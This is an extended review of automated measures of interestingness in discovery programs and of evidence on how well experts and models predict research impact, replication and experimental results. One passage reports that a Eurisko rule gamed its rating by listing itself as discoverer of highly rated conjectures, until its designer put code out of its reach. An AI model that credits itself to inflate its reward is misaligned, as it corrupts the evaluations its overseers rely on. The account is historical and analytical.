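Since the 1970s, programmers have tried to write programs that score how interesting an idea is, so that the programs can choose their own problems. The hard part is deciding where the standard for what is interesting should come from.

### Rules written by hand

An early program called AM (Lenat, 1976) looked for new concepts in elementary mathematics. It started with about 250 rules of thumb and 115 simple concepts about sets. AM used some rules to propose what to explore next and others to estimate how interesting the results were. It kept a list of possible tasks with reasons for each, and always took the one with the best reasons.

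One of AM's rules was to look at the inputs that give a function's most extreme outputs, whenever those outputs have an order. AM applied this to the function that lists a number's divisors, ordering the lists by length. The rule picked out the numbers with the fewest divisors, which led AM to the primes. AM also arrived at the natural numbers and multiplication, and conjectured that every number breaks down into primes in only one way. On its own, it found nothing new to mathematicians, and its progress eventually stalled.

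*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983), a paper on AM's successor, argues that much of AM's early success came from its programming language, Lisp. AM stored each concept as a short piece of code and made new concepts by changing the code. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets gives a list of lists. Lisp suits mathematics so well that small changes like this often produced something useful. As AM went on, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and changes to code that long rarely worked.

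Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, blames a different fault. AM reached numbers through a rule that replaced every item in a list with the same symbol, which made any two lists of the same length identical. Lenat saw that these lists behaved like numbers and named them "Numbers". The rule couldn't work on the concepts it had produced, so AM used it only once. Both explanations may be right. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich complained that researchers had not done the follow-up studies needed to find out why AM succeeded and failed.

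Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could also change its own rules. Fleets it designed won a national tournament of a space war game in 1981 and 1982. But Eurisko could compare designs by simulating battles, so it didn't have to judge what was interesting. Lenat also checked its rules after every 12 hours or so of running, deleted the ones he thought were bad and rewarded the ones he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win. In mathematics, where no simulation could show which ideas were better, Eurisko found no powerful new rules specific to sets or numbers.

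One of Eurisko's rules quickly earned a rating of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat found that whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. To stop this kind of thing, he had to put some of the code where Eurisko couldn't modify it.

### Rewarding what a program has just learned

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposes a measure that needs no list of interesting features. On his account, data are interesting to a learner while it is still finding shorter ways to describe them. A description is a program that reproduces everything the learner has observed, and its length is in bits. The learner's reward is

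length of the old description − length of the new description

with both descriptions covering the same data. The invented figures below show the reward for three kinds of data.

| What the learner observes | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A screen that stays black | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Random noise | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Binary digits of π, which the learner comes to recognise | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 |

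The black screen is boring because the learner already has a short description of it, while noise is boring because no shorter description exists, even though every new bit is a surprise. The digits of π are rewarding only until the learner recognises them. Schmidhuber counts a very large reduction in description length as a discovery, such as Newton's law of gravity, which greatly shortens the description of many falling objects. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) similarly suggests that a program could rank new theorems by how much they compress the existing network of proofs.

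The learner has to do the work before it can calculate the reward, whereas a researcher choosing a problem needs to know beforehand. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask whether past progress predicts future progress. Suppose the last improvement came from a model of *m* bits, and the learner has since tried models of up to *t* bits without another. For data from two simple kinds of random source, the chance of any further improvement is roughly proportional to

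2^−(*t* − *m*)

Each extra bit of complexity without progress therefore halves the chance. How recently the learner last made progress matters far more than how much it made.

This is a possible test for telling a dead end from a temporary setback, and it favours giving up early. Lenat designed Eurisko on the opposite principle. He thought that a program that leaves each topic when progress slows will make only superficial discoveries, because research fields often stagnate between bursts of discovery. The proof doesn't settle the disagreement, because research problems may not resemble data from a simple random source.

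### Searching without a goal

A simpler approach is to reward a program for doing something it hasn't done before. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested this by evolving controllers for a simulated robot in a maze. The usual method rewards robots that finish close to the exit. In a deceptive maze, a dead end may lie beside the exit, while the real route first leads away from the exit. Robots stuck in the dead end get high scores, and their descendants stay there.

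Novelty search ignores the exit. It compares the place where a robot finishes with the places where others have finished, and averages the distances to the *k* nearest:

novelty = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ) / *k*

If the three nearest finishing points are 1, 2 and 3 metres away, the score is 2. Once many robots have finished in the dead end, another robot that finishes there scores almost nothing. A robot that gets a little further along the real route scores well, even though it finishes further from the exit than they did. Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search did significantly better than rewarding closeness to the goal, both in the maze and in teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk.

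*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that measuring closeness to a goal helps a search less as the goal becomes more ambitious. This is a good argument against scoring early research by how near it seems to a distant breakthrough. But the maze walls help novelty search a great deal, because a robot soon runs out of new places to go except along the correct route. Research has no such walls, so a program could produce new projects forever by changing the dataset or adding a condition to a theorem. Somebody also has to choose how to measure novelty. In an early attempt to add judgment, Woolley and Stanley had a person watch the robots' behaviours on a screen and select the interesting ones.

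Quality-diversity methods combine novelty with a measure of performance. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced the best-known one, MAP-Elites. The user chooses a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides their possible values into a grid. Each cell of the grid holds the best robot of that kind so far. The program repeatedly copies a stored robot with small random changes, measures the new robot's features and performance, and finds its cell. It then updates the archive by a simple rule:

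store the new robot if its cell is empty, or if it performs better than the robot already there

Suppose a new short, heavy robot walks at 2 km/h. If no robot in the archive is short and heavy, the program keeps it, even if a tall robot walks at 6 km/h. If the archive already has a short, heavy robot that walks at 3 km/h, the program discards the new one. AlphaEvolve similarly keeps the best program of each type.

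The archive prevents one successful design from replacing all the others, but only along the features the user chose. If a research archive sorted projects by method and dataset, a new question would share a cell with an old one that used the same method and dataset, and could be discarded. Adding features makes the grid grow quickly, since six features with ten levels each give a million cells. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, note that MAP-Elites already needs a great many evaluations.

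### Asking a language model what people would find interesting

Language models offer a way to avoid choosing features by hand. *OMNI* (2023) assumes that a model trained on a large amount of human writing has learned what people find interesting, even though nobody can define it. A learning agent can use the model's answers to decide which tasks to practise next. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) also has language models invent the tasks and write the code for them. A language model then judges whether each new task is interesting compared with the most similar ones in the archive, for example because it is novel, surprising or worthwhile.

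Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that this relies on human taste. An AI system knows different things from a person and learns differently, so the task that would teach a person most may not teach the system most. They also doubt that a language model can tell promising directions from dead ends in areas people have never explored. Relying on human taste is less of a drawback when the research is meant for people, although a program that does so will tend to share their blind spots.

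*Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026) uses a language model as a much stricter judge. For each new conjecture, an agent with a budget of $3.50 and 60 steps decides whether a strong researcher should spend much time on it. The agent must try to show that the conjecture is false, already known, easy, or a routine variation on earlier work. It must also find the closest earlier results and state how the conjecture goes beyond them. These checks should remove many conjectures that are new only in trivial ways, but a conjecture could pass them all and still lead to no further results.

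### Learning what mathematicians value

Programs can also learn what counts as interesting. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) had a language model write functions that score how interesting mathematical concepts are, and improved the functions by evolutionary search. Each function guided a program as it built new definitions and conjectures from a small starting set. They scored each function by how many of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory number theory book the program reached in 60 seconds.

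For comparison, Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried several hand-written measures from HR, a program published in 2000. The table gives average results for runs that started from basic arithmetic.

| What guided the program | Textbook items found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.4 |
| HR's novelty measure | 5.1 |
| Five HR measures combined equally | 5.9 |
| HR's preference for concepts that take few steps to build | 8.6 |
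| Best of 64 functions that GPT-4o wrote without evolution | 9.5 |
| Functions evolved with FunSearch | 22.4 |
| Functions evolved with EvoAbstract, which also saves useful pieces of code | 24.0 |

Choosing by novelty was little better than choosing at random, while the evolved functions did far better than any hand-written measure. The difference between the last two rows is too small to mean much, because EvoAbstract's results varied widely over only four runs. Even the best functions had obvious faults. For example, they rated equality too highly, so the program produced many redundant or empty statements. The textbook is also a limited standard, since a valuable concept that isn't in it gets no credit.

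In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) studied which theorems the contributors to Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, had marked as main results, put on lists or given names. He then trained a simple model to predict these choices from features of each theorem and its proof, such as their lengths and how long a chain of earlier results the proof rests on.

Given a main result and another theorem from the same area of mathematics, the model ranked the main result higher 78% of the time. The length of the chain alone gave 73%. A language model given only the theorem's statement scored 76%, and 81% when combined with the features. The standard was fairly consistent. A single set of weights kept at least 91% of the model's advantage over chance for each of the three kinds of choice, and separate weights for each area of mathematics didn't help. Mathematicians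 generally favoured theorems whose proofs were long relative to the statement and drew on several areas.

Knowing how often later proofs used a theorem did not improve these predictions, so a program could estimate a theorem's interest as soon as it had a proof. However, the features were poor at distinguishing close variants, so a program that relied on them could find the right area and still state the wrong theorem. When Gangloff mixed real theorems with duller versions written by a language model, the features identified the real one in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for guessing.

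Definitions were much harder. The features available when somebody wrote a definition identified the important one in 61% of pairs, and the language model did so in 55%. Later use was a better guide, at 68%. This matters for whether AI can found a paradigm, because new paradigms usually need new concepts, and the value of those concepts may not show until people have worked with them. Gangloff suggests that a program could keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by their use. His language models dated from 2024, so current ones may do better. He didn't test how well mathematicians can pick out important definitions in advance.

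### Following up surprises

Outside mathematics, an agent can look for results that change its beliefs. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) asks a language model many times whether a hypothesis is true, runs an analysis to test it, and asks again with the results. If the model answers yes 2 times out of 10 before the analysis and 9 times out of 10 afterwards, the hypothesis gets a high score for surprise. The system uses these scores to decide which hypotheses to explore further.

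A result that surprises the model may be well known to specialists or come from a mistake in the analysis. *StatefulDiscovery* (2026) tries to deal with such mistakes by adding a separate stage that judges the claims.

An agent also has to notice the surprise. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) put agents in simulated worlds with altered laws of physics. In one world, a hidden force drives a red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object stops the force for ten time steps. GPT-6 Astra was holding a blue ball and was about to test collisions when the red ball started moving. The model put off the test, measured the delay and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar movement but carried on with its planned tests.

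GPT-6 Astra still discovered only 16.7% of the altered laws when it explored freely. This rose to 28.6% when it was told that the laws might be altered and given a clue about each world, but a person had to supply that information.

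## How much depends on the choice of problem, and how well experts predict results

Most programs that score how interesting an idea is use a standard that comes directly or indirectly from people. How useful that standard is depends on how much choosing a good problem matters and how well experts can recognise one in advance.

### Unequal output

In 1926 the mathematician Alfred Lotka counted how many papers individual chemists and physicists had written. He found that the number of authors with *n* papers is roughly

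(number of authors with one paper) / *n*²

Lotka's law implies that for every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 have two, 11 have three and one has ten. If nobody writes more than 100 papers, it also implies that the 6% of authors with ten or more write about 45% of all papers.

William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, found similar differences between people in the same line of work. Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, reported that some researchers published at least fifty times as fast as others. He suggested that output is a product of about eight factors. They are the ability to think of a good problem, to work on it, to recognise a worthwhile result, to decide when to stop and write up, to write adequately and to profit from criticism, plus the determination to submit the paper and the persistence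 to revise it. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at all eight produces

1.5⁸ ≈ 26

times as much, although no single difference is remarkable.

Three of the eight skills are matters of taste: finding the problem, recognising the result and knowing when to stop. A researcher who is 50% better at only those three produces about 3.4 times as much. If AI tools made everybody equally good at the other five, the gap between these two researchers would shrink from 26 times to 3.4 times, all of it due to taste.

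Shockley's formula isn't a measurement, and mathscinotes' *Product Design vs Research* (2016) compares it to the Drake equation for the number of civilisations in the galaxy, which is mainly useful for starting discussions. Schwartz, in *Research Productivity and Publication Output*, argues that intellectual traits, education, institutional support and available time do little to explain why some scholars publish more than others. Small early advantages can grow, because a scientist with a few successes gets more money and better students. A count of papers also gives a trivial paper the same weight as a great one.

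The value of ideas is probably even more unequal than the number of papers. An article from the American Institute of Physics (1991) describes about 75 industrial researchers who had some 10,000 casual ideas in a decade. They wrote up about 1,000 as invention memos and applied for about 100 patents. About 10 inventions were commercially significant, and one changed an industry. People chose which ideas to pursue at each stage, so we can't tell from these figures how many good ideas they dropped.

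### Skill and luck in scientific careers

In 2016 Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, used citations to separate a scientist's lasting ability from luck. They studied 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years, and counted the citations each paper had received ten years after publication. In their model,

citations = *Q* × *p*

where *Q* belongs to the scientist and stays the same from paper to paper, and *p* is the potential of the particular project. Every scientist draws *p* at random from the same distribution.

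Both quantities are roughly lognormal. The variance of the logarithm is 0.93 for *p* and 0.21 for *Q*, so luck in this sense accounts for about four fifths of the variation between papers. A paper gets about 1.6 times the typical number of citations if its author's *Q* is one standard deviation above the median, and about 2.6 times if the project's *p* is.

*Q* still matters greatly over a whole career. A physicist with a *Q* of 1.2 needs to write at least 100 papers before the best can be expected to reach 30 citations. With the same number of papers, a physicist with a *Q* of 10 can expect about 250 citations for the best one. Doubling the number of papers adds about 7 citations to the first physicist's best paper and more than 50 to the second's.

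Sinatra and colleagues also found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won one for work he did after Yale had forced him to retire. Physicists tended to publish their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers. But when Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the order of each physicist's papers, they got the same pattern, so the timing depends only on how many papers physicists write each year.

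Among 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, 95% had no more difference in *Q* between the first and second halves of their work than chance would produce. If taste improved with experience, and citations captured the improvement, *Q* should rise over a career. Perhaps researchers learn most of their taste before they publish much, or keep learning only fast enough to replace what goes out of date. The main sample also leaves out people who quit early, who may have included those with the worst taste.

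### What Q measures

The model assumes that everyone picks projects at random from the same pool, which, taken literally, rules out skill at choosing problems. But a lasting talent for choosing them would still show up in *Q*, mixed with technical skill, money, good students and fame, because the data contain only the product of *Q* and *p*. For example, a physicist who always picks projects with twice the usual potential and carries them out with average skill would get the same citations, and therefore the same *Q*, as one who picks average projects and carries them out twice as well.

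Sinatra and colleagues found that leaving out individual collaborators hardly changed a scientist's *Q*, so *Q* doesn't usually come from one famous co-author. They don't know how much of it comes from education, institution, gender or the size of the field. Reputation is especially hard to separate from *Q*, because a well-known author may get more citations for the same work, year after year. *Q* identified Nobel laureates better than total citations or the number of papers did, but prize committees may respond to reputation too.

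To isolate taste, researchers would have to choose from the same list of projects and have the same team carry out their choices, much as Kanke had the same two AI systems code every agent's experiments. Without such a test, the Q-model gives only a rough limit on the effect of taste. If *Q* reflected only taste, a physicist one standard deviation above the middle would gain a factor of 1.6 from it. Models of AI progress require an estimate of this gap between researchers, which can't be measured directly from citation records.

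The model treats *p* as luck, but some of it may be luck only because scientists can't foresee which projects will do well. Someone who could foresee this would gain far more than a factor of 1.6. Several large experiments bear on how much of *p* is foreseeable, because they tested how well experts predict research outcomes.

### Two committees for the same papers

If experts can recognise valuable work, two groups of them should usually pick the same papers. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tested this in 2014 and 2021 by sending about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees.

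In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence revisit the 2014 experiment, which they ran as the conference's programme chairs. The two committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers. Both accepted 22 papers, and each accepted about 22 others that the other rejected. So another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers, but the sample is small, and the true share could be well above or below half.

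*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 882 papers. The reviewers did not know that a second committee had the same paper. The committees disagreed about 23% of the papers, compared with an expected 35% if they had accepted the same number at random. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%, compared with 77% if the decisions had been random.

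The committees agreed least about the best papers. NeurIPS gives a few papers a talk or other special attention. One set of committees recommended 29 papers for this and the other 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. These choices matter most if research value is heavy-tailed.

Some of the disagreement arose because one committee found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed, not because their tastes differed. When Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the senior reviewers what the other committee had written, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline, 45% that their own committee's decision was right, and 7% that the other committee's was.

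Co-authors also disagree about their papers, which they know far better than a reviewer does. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked authors to rank their own submissions, co-authors disagreed about the relative merits of their joint papers about a third of the time. Authors also overestimated their chances of acceptance. The median author gave a paper a 70% chance, while the actual rate was about 26%.

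Cortes and Lawrence estimated where the disagreement comes from by splitting each reviewer's score into three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so after a correction for leniency, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

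### What reviewers' scores predict

Two committees could agree perfectly and both be wrong, for example if they accepted the papers with the most references. So Cortes and Lawrence also compared the 2014 scores with the logarithm of each paper's citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, most of which had appeared elsewhere, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

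Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than strong ones. Part of the difference may be statistical, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. Reviewers also based their scores partly on rigour, and a rigorous paper need not be influential. When reviewers separately judged whether a paper might have a major impact, their answers had a correlation of 0.16 with the citations of accepted papers. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had a stronger correlation with citations, at 0.25, perhaps because clear papers make reviewers confident and are also easier to cite.

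Grant reviewers come closer to real problem selection, since they judge work before it is done. They also often disagree with one another, according to several studies that Beygelzimer and colleagues cite. Their scores are harder to check against later results, because an unfunded proposal may never become a project. Comparing only funded proposals would have the same weakness as comparing only accepted papers, since funded proposals mostly have high scores.

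### Whether a finding replicates

Predicting whether a published result will hold up is a narrower task, with a clear answer. In a replication market, researchers trade contracts that pay one token if a replication of a study finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction, and nothing otherwise. A price of 0.70 implies about a 70% chance that the result will replicate. The traders can read the original paper and the replication plan.

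*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four prediction-market projects covering 103 findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences. The markets correctly predicted whether a finding would replicate in 73% of cases, compared with 66% for a survey of the same people. Guessing would have been right about half the time, since 49% of the findings replicated. The traders were too optimistic in all four projects, and their average price of 0.63 implied that 63% of the findings would replicate.

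Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, found that forecasts were less accurate for well-known psychology studies. Market prices had a correlation of 0.43 with the outcomes, compared with 0.58 in the pooled projects, and survey forecasts had a correlation of 0.26. Market prices implied that 70% of the studies would replicate, but 57% did.

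The largest test was part of SCORE, a US government-funded programme to find quick ways of judging whether social science is credible. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that 49% of the 164 papers tested replicated successfully. Hundreds of people predicted the outcomes, some in markets and others in structured group discussions. They were right about three-quarters of the time across 132 replications, according to The New York Times (2026).

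*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports more detailed results for 37 especially powerful replications. Given one finding that replicated and one that didn't, either method would give the first a higher chance of replicating about 76% of the time.

Predicting whether a finding will replicate may not require much taste. Gordon and colleagues found that replication was also related to the strength of the original statistical evidence, which a forecaster can see in the paper. Experience may not help much either. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science* (2025), beginners and more experienced forecasters did not differ significantly in accuracy. Whether a finding replicates also doesn't show whether it is interesting.

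### How an experiment will come out

To choose between experiments, a researcher has to predict their results. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) tested how well experts do this, using a deliberately dull task. Nearly 10,000 online workers pressed the "a" and "b" keys in turn for ten minutes and scored a point for each pair. DellaVigna and Pope divided them into 18 groups whose instructions differed by one paragraph. Some workers earned a bonus for points, for example, and others earned money for charity or learned how well other people had done. DellaVigna and Pope then showed 208 academic experts the results for three groups and asked them to forecast the average score in each of the other 15.

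The average of the experts' forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results. It missed by 93 points on average, or about 5% of a typical score, while individual experts missed by an average of 169. The average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Averaging the forecasts of 5 experts reduced the error to 114 points, and averaging 20 reduced it to 99.

Among the experts, those with many citations predicted no better than those with few, and having written a paper on the kind of incentive in question didn't help either. Full professors were, if anything, slightly less accurate than assistant professors. Experts as a group came closer to the actual scores than students or online workers did. But students and online workers ranked the 15 conditions just as well, and ranking is what a researcher needs to do to pick the best one.

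The task may have made expertise look less useful than it is. The experts spent only a few minutes on their forecasts, and DellaVigna and Pope note that experts might do better where economic or institutional details matter. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) covers a much wider range, with 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Expertise in the field still didn't improve accuracy, although academics did slightly better than other people. Forecasters overestimated how well treatments would work, and the more confident ones were less accurate.

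Some people are nevertheless better than others at predicting results, and their track record is a better guide to this skill than their academic title. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that forecasters who were accurate about one study tended to be accurate about others. DellaVigna and Pope used students' accuracy on some of the conditions, along with measures such as effort and confidence, to identify the most promising fifth of undergraduates and PhD students. These students beat the academic experts by about 15% on conditions not used to select them.

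### Comparing the three kinds of prediction

These studies report accuracy in different ways. A common scale is how often a forecaster would put two items in the right order, where guessing gives 50%. If forecasts and outcomes both follow bell curves with a correlation of *r*, the share of pairs in the right order is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

with the angle in radians. The figures below use this formula, except for replication, where the share comes directly from the SCORE forecasts. They are approximate.

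| What people predicted | Whose prediction | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a finding replicates | Many forecasters combined | 76% |
| Which condition of an experiment scores higher | One typical forecaster | 64% |
| Which condition of an experiment scores higher | Average of 208 experts | 82% |
| Which rejected paper gets more citations | Reviewers' overall score | 57% |
| Which accepted paper gets more citations | Reviewers' impact score | 55% |
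| Which accepted paper gets more citations | Reviewers' overall score | 52% |

People are worst at predicting how much a piece of research will matter, and problem selection depends most on that prediction. The comparison isn't quite fair, because each paper had only a few reviewers and accepted papers are hard to tell apart. Tong and colleagues' trained model scored 83% on pairs of papers, but that result doesn't belong in this table because they chose pairs with a wide gap in citations.

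### A low bar and poor labels

A machine can more easily be useful when people predict results poorly. Suppose a researcher chooses among ten projects, whose potential varies as much as *p* does in the Q-model, by taking the one a judge ranks highest. The table compares that project's typical value with that of one picked at random.

| Pairs the judge puts in the right order | Typical value of the chosen project |
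|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 |
| 55% | 1.3 |
| 60% | 1.6 |
| 70% | 2.4 |
| 100% | 4.4 |

A judge who gets 60% of pairs right gives a researcher about the same advantage as a *Q* one standard deviation above the middle. A machine that got 70% right would help much more. The 4.4 is probably unattainable, because some of the luck in *p* comes after the researcher chooses a problem, such as when a rival publishes first.

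The same weakness makes human judgments poor labels for training and testing. A model that always correctly predicted which of two rejected NeurIPS papers would get more citations would agree with the 2014 reviewers' scores on only 57% of pairs. It would therefore score barely better than guessing on a test that used those scores as the right answers. Tests such as *TASTE*, which score a model by its agreement with experienced researchers, have the same problem to the extent that those researchers are wrong.

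A model trained on many people's judgments can still do better than most of those people, because their individual errors partly cancel out. The NeurIPS impact score allows a rough estimate of how much better. Its correlation between the two committees was only 0.27, so most of it was noise. A standard correction estimates what its correlation with citations would be if unlimited reviewers had scored every paper:

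0.16 / √0.27 ≈ 0.31

That would raise the share of pairs in the right order from 55% to about 60%, which is the most a model could gain by learning the reviewers' average opinion perfectly.

Averaging can't remove errors that most people share. The average forecast of all 208 experts in DellaVigna and Pope's study still missed by 93 points, hardly better than the average of 20. Traders expected too many findings to replicate in every project that Gordon and colleagues pooled, and a model trained on their prices would overestimate replication too. Developers can correct for such an error if they know about it. The Social Science Prediction Platform, which collected DellaVigna and Vivalt's forecasts, recommends moving forecasts towards realistic benchmarks and giving more weight to people who have been accurate before. Developers who buy expert labels could do the same, but they would first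 need outcomes to check the experts against.

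## Machine forecasts of scientific impact and of experimental results

A model trained on experts' opinions learns their mistakes too, but a model can also learn from records of which topics researchers took up, which papers they cited and which experiments worked. Developers have used such records to build two kinds of forecaster. One predicts where a field will go and which work will be influential, which could help with problem selection. The other predicts how an experiment will turn out before anyone runs it, which could help with experimental taste.

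### Networks of concepts

Early forecasts of a field's direction were based only on which concepts appeared together in papers, not on what the papers argued. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022) describes Science4Cast, a benchmark based on more than 100,000 AI papers. Its network contains about 64,000 concepts, with a link between any two that appear in the same paper. According to *A Method to Predict Semantic Relations on Artificial Intelligence Papers* (2022), entrants in the Science4Cast competition received the network as of 2017 and predicted which unlinked pairs would be linked by 2020.

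The simplest rule counts the neighbours that two concepts share. Suppose no paper has combined reinforcement learning with protein design, but each has a link to "neural network" and to "sequence optimisation". They share two neighbours, though the first means little because so many concepts have a link to it. A rule called resource allocation, one of several that *Network-based link prediction of scientific concepts* (2022) discusses, corrects for this:

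score = sum, over the shared neighbours, of 1 / (number of links the neighbour has)

If "neural network" has 10,000 links and "sequence optimisation" has 20, the score is 0.0001 + 0.05 = 0.0501, almost all of it from the rarer concept. Krenn and colleagues found that the strongest entries used carefully chosen features of the concept network and beat systems that learned everything from the raw data.

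A new link shows that somebody combined two concepts, but not whether the result was good. Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, therefore added citations to a network built from more than 21 million papers. Their system, Impact4Cast, predicts which pairs of concepts that nobody has yet studied together will have high impact. In most of their experiments, it scored a high-impact pair above a lower-impact pair more than 90% of the time.

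A researcher needs to find the few best pairs among a huge number, which is hard even with an accuracy that sounds far better than that of the reviewers and forecasters in the previous section. Suppose one pair in 1,000 will have high impact, and the scores of both groups follow bell curves that give 90% accuracy. A cut-off low enough to catch half of the high-impact pairs also lets through 3.5% of the others. Out of a million pairs, the researcher gets 500 high-impact ones and about 35,000 others. About one pair in 70 on this list is high-impact, which is 14 times the rate in a random list.

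These networks also can't predict new concepts, which a new paradigm usually needs. The Science4Cast task allows new links only between existing concepts.

DELPHI, which James Weis and Joseph Jacobson of MIT published in 2021, forecasts the impact of existing papers. It learns from a network of papers, authors and journals how influential work begins to spread, which MIT News contrasts with judging a paper by a single number such as its citations. Weis and Jacobson used 42 journals related to biotechnology. In a blinded test on past data, DELPHI identified 19 of 20 seminal biotechnologies from 1980 to 2014, but this figure doesn't measure how many unimportant papers it would also have flagged. They also named 50 papers from 2018 that they expected to reach the top 5% by their measure of impact, which is a fairer test because nobody knew the answers. Because DELPHI needs a paper to start spreading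 first, it is more useful to a funder looking for work to support than to a researcher choosing a problem.

### Forecasts of impact by language models

Language models can use a paper's text as well as its connections. The model Tong and colleagues trained, described earlier, picked the more cited of two papers 83% of the time. *LLM4Impact* (2026) combines a paper's text with its citation network, authors, institution and venue to predict its citations for each of the next five years. Its typical error, on a log scale, is about a third larger in the fifth year than in the first. *PreScience* (2026) tests models on predicting who will collaborate, which earlier work a team will build on, and what its next paper will contribute. Chaining these predictions can produce a simulated literature.

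In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to design a test that models could not pass by remembering the answers. They gave 11 models a fixed collection of evidence, mostly from before January 2025, and no internet access, then asked them to predict what happened later that year. In one task, the models saw four papers' titles, abstracts and authors, all from the same language-processing conference, and picked the paper that would have the most citations. In other tasks, the models predicted a paper's award tier, a professor's next research topics, or how well AI models would score on benchmarks.

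With up to 50 steps for each question, overall accuracy ranged from 31.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 55.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. Letting models search the evidence with tools instead of answering at once raised their accuracy on citations by about 10 percentage points. It hardly helped with awards, where the best model scored 33.6% on 122 papers, against 25% for guessing among the four tiers. Benchmark scores were easy to predict, but the models only had to choose the right fifth of the scale.

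These results probably understate the models' forecasting ability. Ye and colleagues had another model examine 1,759 attempts, and 29% had run out of steps before giving an answer, often because the agent kept repeating itself. All 11 models date from 2025, so current ones should at least waste fewer steps. Ye and colleagues did not test people on the same questions. The citation task also covers a very short period, because they counted citations in November 2025 for papers from conferences held that year. A model could do well by spotting fashionable topics and still miss every paper that becomes highly cited only years later.

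### First demonstrations in neuroscience and social science

The clearest early evidence that models can predict results came from BrainBench, a test described in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024). Neuroscientists rewrote abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* to report a substantially different result, keeping the background and methods the same. Human experts and language models then tried to pick the real abstract from each pair, so guessing would score 50%. On 200 abstracts, 171 human experts averaged 63.4%, and 15 language models averaged 81.4%. The human score rose to 66.2% when counting only the answers of people who rated themselves in the top fifth for expertise on that abstract.

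Luo and colleagues calculated each version's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text word by word. They treated the version with the lower perplexity as the model's answer, so the models did not have to explain their choice. In an example from *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), the perplexities are 1.459 and 2.173, so the first version is the model's answer. They used the gap between the two values as a measure of the model's confidence. Models were right more often when the gap was larger, as people were when they felt more confident.

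In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to forecast the results of 70 survey experiments, which measured 476 effects in representative samples of Americans totaling 105,165 participants. For each experiment, they described an imaginary participant to GPT-4, showed it one of the experiment's messages, and asked how that person would respond. They repeated this for many kinds of people and took the difference between the average answers to two messages as the forecast.

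GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, at least as good as forecasts by people. The average forecast of DellaVigna and Pope's 208 experts had a correlation of 0.77, but on a different task. On large studies that test many treatments at once, GPT-4's correlations were lower, though comparable to those of experts' combined forecasts.

A forecaster can rank treatments well and still misjudge the size of their effects. Steve Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, points out that the effects GPT-4 forecast were about twice as big as the real ones. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who believes such a forecast will recruit a quarter of the people required. A study planned to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect will then have about a 29% chance. Bickley also notes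 that combining the model's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone.

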